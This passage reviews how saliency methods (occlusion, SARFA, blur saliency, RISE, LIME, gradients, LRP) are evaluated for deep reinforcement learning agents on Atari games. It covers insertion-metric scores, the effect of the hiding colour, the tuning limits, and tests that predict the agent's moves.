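F_Q is used to measure how well a map finds the pixels that matter for the state value V, and F_A is used to do the same for the advantage. F_Q uses the whole Q-value, so it isolates the state value only to the extent that V dominates the Q-value.

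Dividing by Q(I,a) keeps frames with very large Q-values from dominating the average. The researchers also tried rescaling every curve to start at 0 and end at 1, but their agents sometimes valued the fully hidden frame more highly than the real one, which inverted the curve. They chose between these options by comparing the standard deviation of the scores in *Pac-Man*, and did not divide the advantage. F_Q is therefore a ratio while F_A is in units of reward, so the two cannot be compared. Comparisons are meaningful only between methods on the same game and output.

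The metric also requires replacement values for the pixels it hides. Huber and colleagues ran it once with black, which resembles the background of most Atari games, and once with random shades from black to white.

### Occlusion for the value, SARFA for the advantage

These are the mean scores when black is used to hide pixels. The LIME column shows the best of LIME's three versions, and the last column shows the scores for maps of random numbers.

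| Game | Output | Occlusion | Blur saliency | SARFA | RISE | LIME | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pac-Man* | Q-value | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.83 | 0.53 |
| *Pac-Man* | Advantage | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| *Frostbite* | Q-value | 5.65 | 0.58 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 5.12 | 0.51 |
| *Frostbite* | Advantage | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| *Breakout* | Q-value | 3.16 | 3.04 | 1.97 | 3.39 | 7.48 | 2.13 |
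| *Breakout* | Advantage | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| *Space Invaders* | Q-value | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| *Space Invaders* | Advantage | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

In *Pac-Man*, occlusion scores almost four times as much as SARFA on the Q-value but less than SARFA on the advantage. The ranking reverses in the same way in *Frostbite*. The formulas imply this result, since SARFA's softmax cancels any change that all the Q-values share. The result is also consistent with the SARFA maps of *Pac-Man* that the researchers inspected, in which the score display did not appear.

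*Breakout* and *Space Invaders* are exceptions because LIME ranks first on the Q-value in both, and on the advantage in *Breakout*. In *Breakout*, SARFA also does worse than a random map on the Q-value, and occlusion does worse than a random map on the advantage. But the order of occlusion and SARFA still reverses between the Q-value and the advantage in all four games.

The scores vary a lot between frames. Occlusion's 3.08 in *Pac-Man* has a standard deviation of 3.2, and LIME's 7.48 in *Breakout* has one of 9.6, so the best method on average may do badly on a particular frame. Averages over 1,000 independent frames would still be precise, but these frames come from continuous play, in which neighbours look nearly alike. If they carried only as much information as 50 independent frames, the gap between occlusion and SARFA on the *Pac-Man* Q-value would still be over four standard errors,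 but the gap on the advantage would be slightly under two. Each game has only one trained agent, so the results do not show how much the ranking depends on the training run.

Huber and colleagues give different relevance terms for SARFA in the preprint and the journal article but report the same scores in both, so the difference is probably an error in the write-up rather than a sign of different experiments. Anyone who reuses their code should still check which formula it contains.

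### Scores above one

Every Q-value curve ends at 1, when the frame is complete, so an average of 5.65 means that partly hidden *Frostbite* frames had Q-values several times as high as the complete frame's. Huber and colleagues take a large area under the curve as a sign that the map found the most important pixels. The area also depends on whether the map ranks pixels that raise the Q-value ahead of those that lower it.

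Suppose the Q-value is 3 when the frame is hidden, a dot adds 2 and a ghost subtracts 4, so the complete frame has a Q-value of 1. A signed map ranks the dot first and the ghost last:

| Order of uncovering | Nothing visible | One object visible | Both visible | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot, then ghost | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Ghost, then dot | 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The second order is correct for a map that ranks objects by the size of their influence, but it gets a third of the score. Blur saliency produces this kind of map because it squares the changes it measures. Its low scores in *Pac-Man* and *Frostbite*, barely above those of random maps for the Q-value, therefore do not prove that it missed the regions the agent depends on. Measuring the absolute change in the output at each step would make the metric treat signed and unsigned maps more equally.

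Part of the excess may also come from the masked frames. A *Frostbite* screen that is black except for a few patches never occurs in the game, and a network can output almost any Q-value for it.

### When the hiding colour changes

Occlusion and SARFA owed much of their success to a match between two colours. In the main experiment both methods hid parts of the frame with black, as the metric did. With random hiding, their *Pac-Man* scores fell below those of a random map. Huber and colleagues then changed occlusion's squares to grey and SARFA's black circles to blurred ones, leaving all other settings alone:

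| *Pac-Man* map | Q-value, black hiding | Q-value, random hiding | Advantage, black hiding | Advantage, random hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion, grey | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| SARFA, black | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blur | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

The colour of the occluding square matters as much as the choice of method. A black square on a black background changes nothing, so black occlusion gives the empty parts of the maze a score of zero. But when a test covers the frame with random noise, uncovering an empty part removes noise that the network may be responding to. Grey squares suit this test better, probably because random shades average out to grey.

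Blurring, which was meant to avoid having to choose a colour, also favoured random hiding. Huber and colleagues write that after the change, both methods fell to about the level of random maps when the metric used black. This understates SARFA's performance in *Space Invaders*, where its advantage score with blur is still 0.44, compared with 0.13 for a random map.

The split between value and advantage is less consistent with random hiding, even with the better-matched perturbations. In *Pac-Man* and *Frostbite*, grey occlusion still does better on the Q-value and blurred SARFA on the advantage, though the advantage scores in *Frostbite* are close, at 0.73 to 0.66. In *Space Invaders*, grey occlusion is ahead on both outputs, by 1.04 to 1.02 on the advantage. In *Breakout*, SARFA is slightly ahead on the Q-value and behind on the advantage. The standard deviations for the advantage in these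 last two games are between 3.5 and 5.8, so the differences there mean little. In the main experiment with random hiding, no method beat the random maps on the advantage in *Frostbite* or *Space Invaders*.

RISE came closest to working under all four conditions, though it didn't do very well under any of them. In the main experiment, it had the best Q-value scores with random hiding in three games, but its score of 0.92 in *Frostbite* was hardly better than the random map's 0.88.

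### Patch size and the three-second limit

Huber and colleagues tested 4,918 combinations of saliency-method settings and ranked them by the insertion metric, rather than adjusting each method until its maps looked reasonable, as researchers often do. They combined the Q-value and advantage results into one standardised number, which is useful for comparing settings of the same method. To keep the main experiment manageable, they used the best combination that produced a map in three seconds or less.

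| Method | Best setting | Score | Seconds | Setting used | Score | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1-pixel square, black | 6.76 | 10.94 | 2-pixel square, black | 2.33 | 2.80 |
| SARFA | Radius 1, black | 7.03 | 12.05 | Radius 2, black | 1.46 | 3.00 |
| Blur saliency | Radius 2 | 3.08 | 5.79 | Radius 3 | 0.94 | 2.62 |
| RISE | 3,000 masks | 3.21 | 5.09 | 1,000 masks | 2.66 | 1.54 |
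| LIME with SLIC | 3,000 samples | 3.99 | 3.13 | 2,000 samples | 3.86 | 2.08 |

The time limit barely affected LIME with SLIC, but it ruled out the finest and best settings for occlusion and SARFA. The main results therefore compare the methods at a given speed on a particular graphics card. Someone who needs a single map and can wait twelve seconds might get a different ranking, probably one more favourable to SARFA.

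For blur saliency, a smaller radius was not always better. Radius 9 scored 0.68, radius 7 −3.94 and radius 5 −0.84. Radius 5 is the closest to the original method's five-pixel mask and spacing, so the benchmark's blur maps are finer than those Greydanus and colleagues published.

Tuning used only ten frames, chosen for their variety. To check that these were enough, the researchers ranked 28 versions of occlusion on the ten frames and on all 1,000 *Pac-Man* frames. The two rankings correlated at 0.95 for the Q-value and 0.96 for the advantage. This supports using the ten frames to tune occlusion for *Pac-Man*, but settings that suit *Pac-Man*'s maze may not suit *Breakout*'s wall of bricks, which could be one reason why the *Breakout* results differed.

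### Blur saliency and the output layer

Huber and colleagues also ran the sanity check with randomised weights and compared the new maps with the originals on three similarity measures. Most methods produced very different maps. LIME's maps stayed similar on one measure that responds to edges, probably because the superpixels keep the same outlines whatever the network's weights are.

Blur saliency's maps changed little when the researchers randomized the output layer, although this layer turns the network's features into a choice of action. Blacking out the circles instead of blurring them made hardly any difference. But when the researchers kept the blur and scored each region by the chosen action's Q-value alone, as occlusion does, the maps depended much more on the output layer.

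Their explanation is that the original score adds up the changes in all the actions and so picks up a general disturbance of the outputs. Some algebra supports this. Let h be the change that a blur causes in the last hidden layer, and W the matrix of output weights, with one row for each of the n actions. The Q-values change by Wh. If the weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ², the average score over many random draws is

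$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\lVert Wh\rVert^2\Big] = \tfrac{n\sigma^2}{2}\lVert h\rVert^2$$

The map from a random output layer tends to show how much each blur changes the hidden layer's activations. A trained output layer gives a similar map unless many of those changes have little effect on its output. The change in a single Q-value, by contrast, can be positive or negative and averages to zero over random weights.

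The correction drops both the other actions and the square. Half the squared change of a single Q-value would still average σ²‖h‖²/2, so part of the improvement may come from restoring the sign. Testing a squared score for the chosen action alone would settle this. Like object saliency, the corrected score is limited because the chosen action's Q-value includes the state value. The insertion results cover only the original blur saliency, so they don't show whether the corrected maps are better at identifying important pixels.

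### Predicting the agent's move from its maps

The benchmark includes neither gradients nor LRP. In *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) compared gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients with occlusion and SARFA by testing whether a map contains enough information to predict the agent's action.

They compute a separate map for every action. Each object counts as a vote for the action to which it contributes most, and the action with the most votes is the prediction. A dot to the west of Pac-Man, for example, should count as a vote for going west. Because distant objects often have high saliency but little effect on the next move, one version counts only objects within a certain distance, and another counts all objects but gives nearby ones more weight. The agreement score is the share of frames in which the prediction matches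 the agent's move.

These scores are for the version with a distance limit. "Grid *Pac-Man*" is a simplified game in which the network receives the objects' positions instead of a picture.

| Game | Occlusion | SARFA | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid *Pac-Man* | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| *Space Invaders* | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
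| *Breakout* | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that perturbation methods are significantly more suitable for this task. In the grid game the gap is large, and the gradient methods do little better than a random guess among four moves. In the three games with pictures, the plain gradient scores close to occlusion and beats it in *Space Invaders*. Weighting the votes by distance gives occlusion a clearer lead in *Ms. Pac-Man* (0.32 against 0.17 for the gradient), but SmoothGrad then comes first in *Space Invaders*. Scores of 0.3 to 0.4 may not be hard to reach, so a baseline that always predicts the agent's most common move would help in judging them.

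The comparison between occlusion and SARFA isolates the effect of SARFA's relevance term. Chen and colleagues applied occlusion to the outputs after the softmax, so its score is the fall in an action's probability, which is the same as SARFA's specificity term. Adding the relevance term lowered the agreement from 0.66 to 0.52 in the grid game and from 0.46 to 0.34 in *Breakout*, and raised it by 0.01 in *Space Invaders*. They also found that when little food is left in the grid game, SARFA links nearby dots with moves other than the one the agent makes. They suspect that the relevance term becomes dominant in those frames, but they do not know why.

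This is evidence that the relevance term does not help predict moves, though Puri and colleagues designed it for a different purpose, to remove features that affect other actions. Huber and colleagues could have made the same comparison with the insertion metric, but they tried occlusion after a softmax only during tuning and used the raw Q-values in the main experiment. Their results therefore do not show how much of SARFA's success on the advantage comes from the softmax alone.

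The softmax also helps the prediction, because a probable action gets votes partly for being probable. Suppose an agent goes left with a probability of 0.9, right with 0.05 and up with 0.05, and removing a dot lowers the logit of left by 0.8 and that of right by 1. Before the softmax, the dot contributes more to going right. After it, the probability of left falls by 0.045 and that of right by only 0.011, because right had little probability to lose, so the dot counts as a vote for left. High agreement shows that the maps are consistent with the agent's choice, but not that each object has the influence its vote suggests.

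The same paper also reports a test that doesn't use saliency maps. The researchers removed all the objects at a given distance from Pac-Man and counted how often the agent changed its move. Removing distant objects rarely changed it. Highlights on distant food in a saliency map are therefore a poor guide to the next move, even if that food matters for the value estimate.

### Gradients, perturbation and LRP on the same agents

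*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares LRP with gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring. All four methods explain the network's last hidden layer, so the choice of output head does not cause differences between their results. The comparison has no equivalent of the insertion metric.

The methods agreed on the broad pattern of training in *Breakout* and *Space Invaders*, but differed in how much saliency they gave each object. For A2C and PPO agents, SmoothGrad gave the *Breakout* bricks a larger share of saliency than the other methods did. In the custom *Pong* games, gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring gave the agent's displayed score more saliency than LRP did. The researchers suggest that saliency on the paddle spills over onto the score when the paddle is near the top of the screen. A viewer who saw only the saliency map produced by blurring could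 easily conclude that the agent uses the score.

An object's size also affects its share of the saliency. When the researchers doubled the ball's size in custom *Pong*, LRP assigned it a much larger share before the agent had learned anything. An object's share at the end of training is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its share at the start.

Their strongest evidence comes from varying the size of DQN agents' replay memories. With larger memories, the share of relevance on the *Breakout* bricks rose from about 25 to about 60 per cent, and the agents coped less well when the bricks changed colour. The maps therefore changed along with the agents' behaviour, though the effect was weaker for QR-DQN.

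Behavioural tests like this one were rare in the work that Atrey and colleagues surveyed. Of the 46 claims drawn from saliency maps, 40 used a map to explain what an agent had learned or why it behaved as it did. Only three of the 46 had further experimental support. Two of these were among the five claims from object maps, and none were among the 21 from Jacobian maps. For one of the three, the extra evidence was saliency maps from additional games. The other two were tested by changing something in the picture to see how the agent responded.
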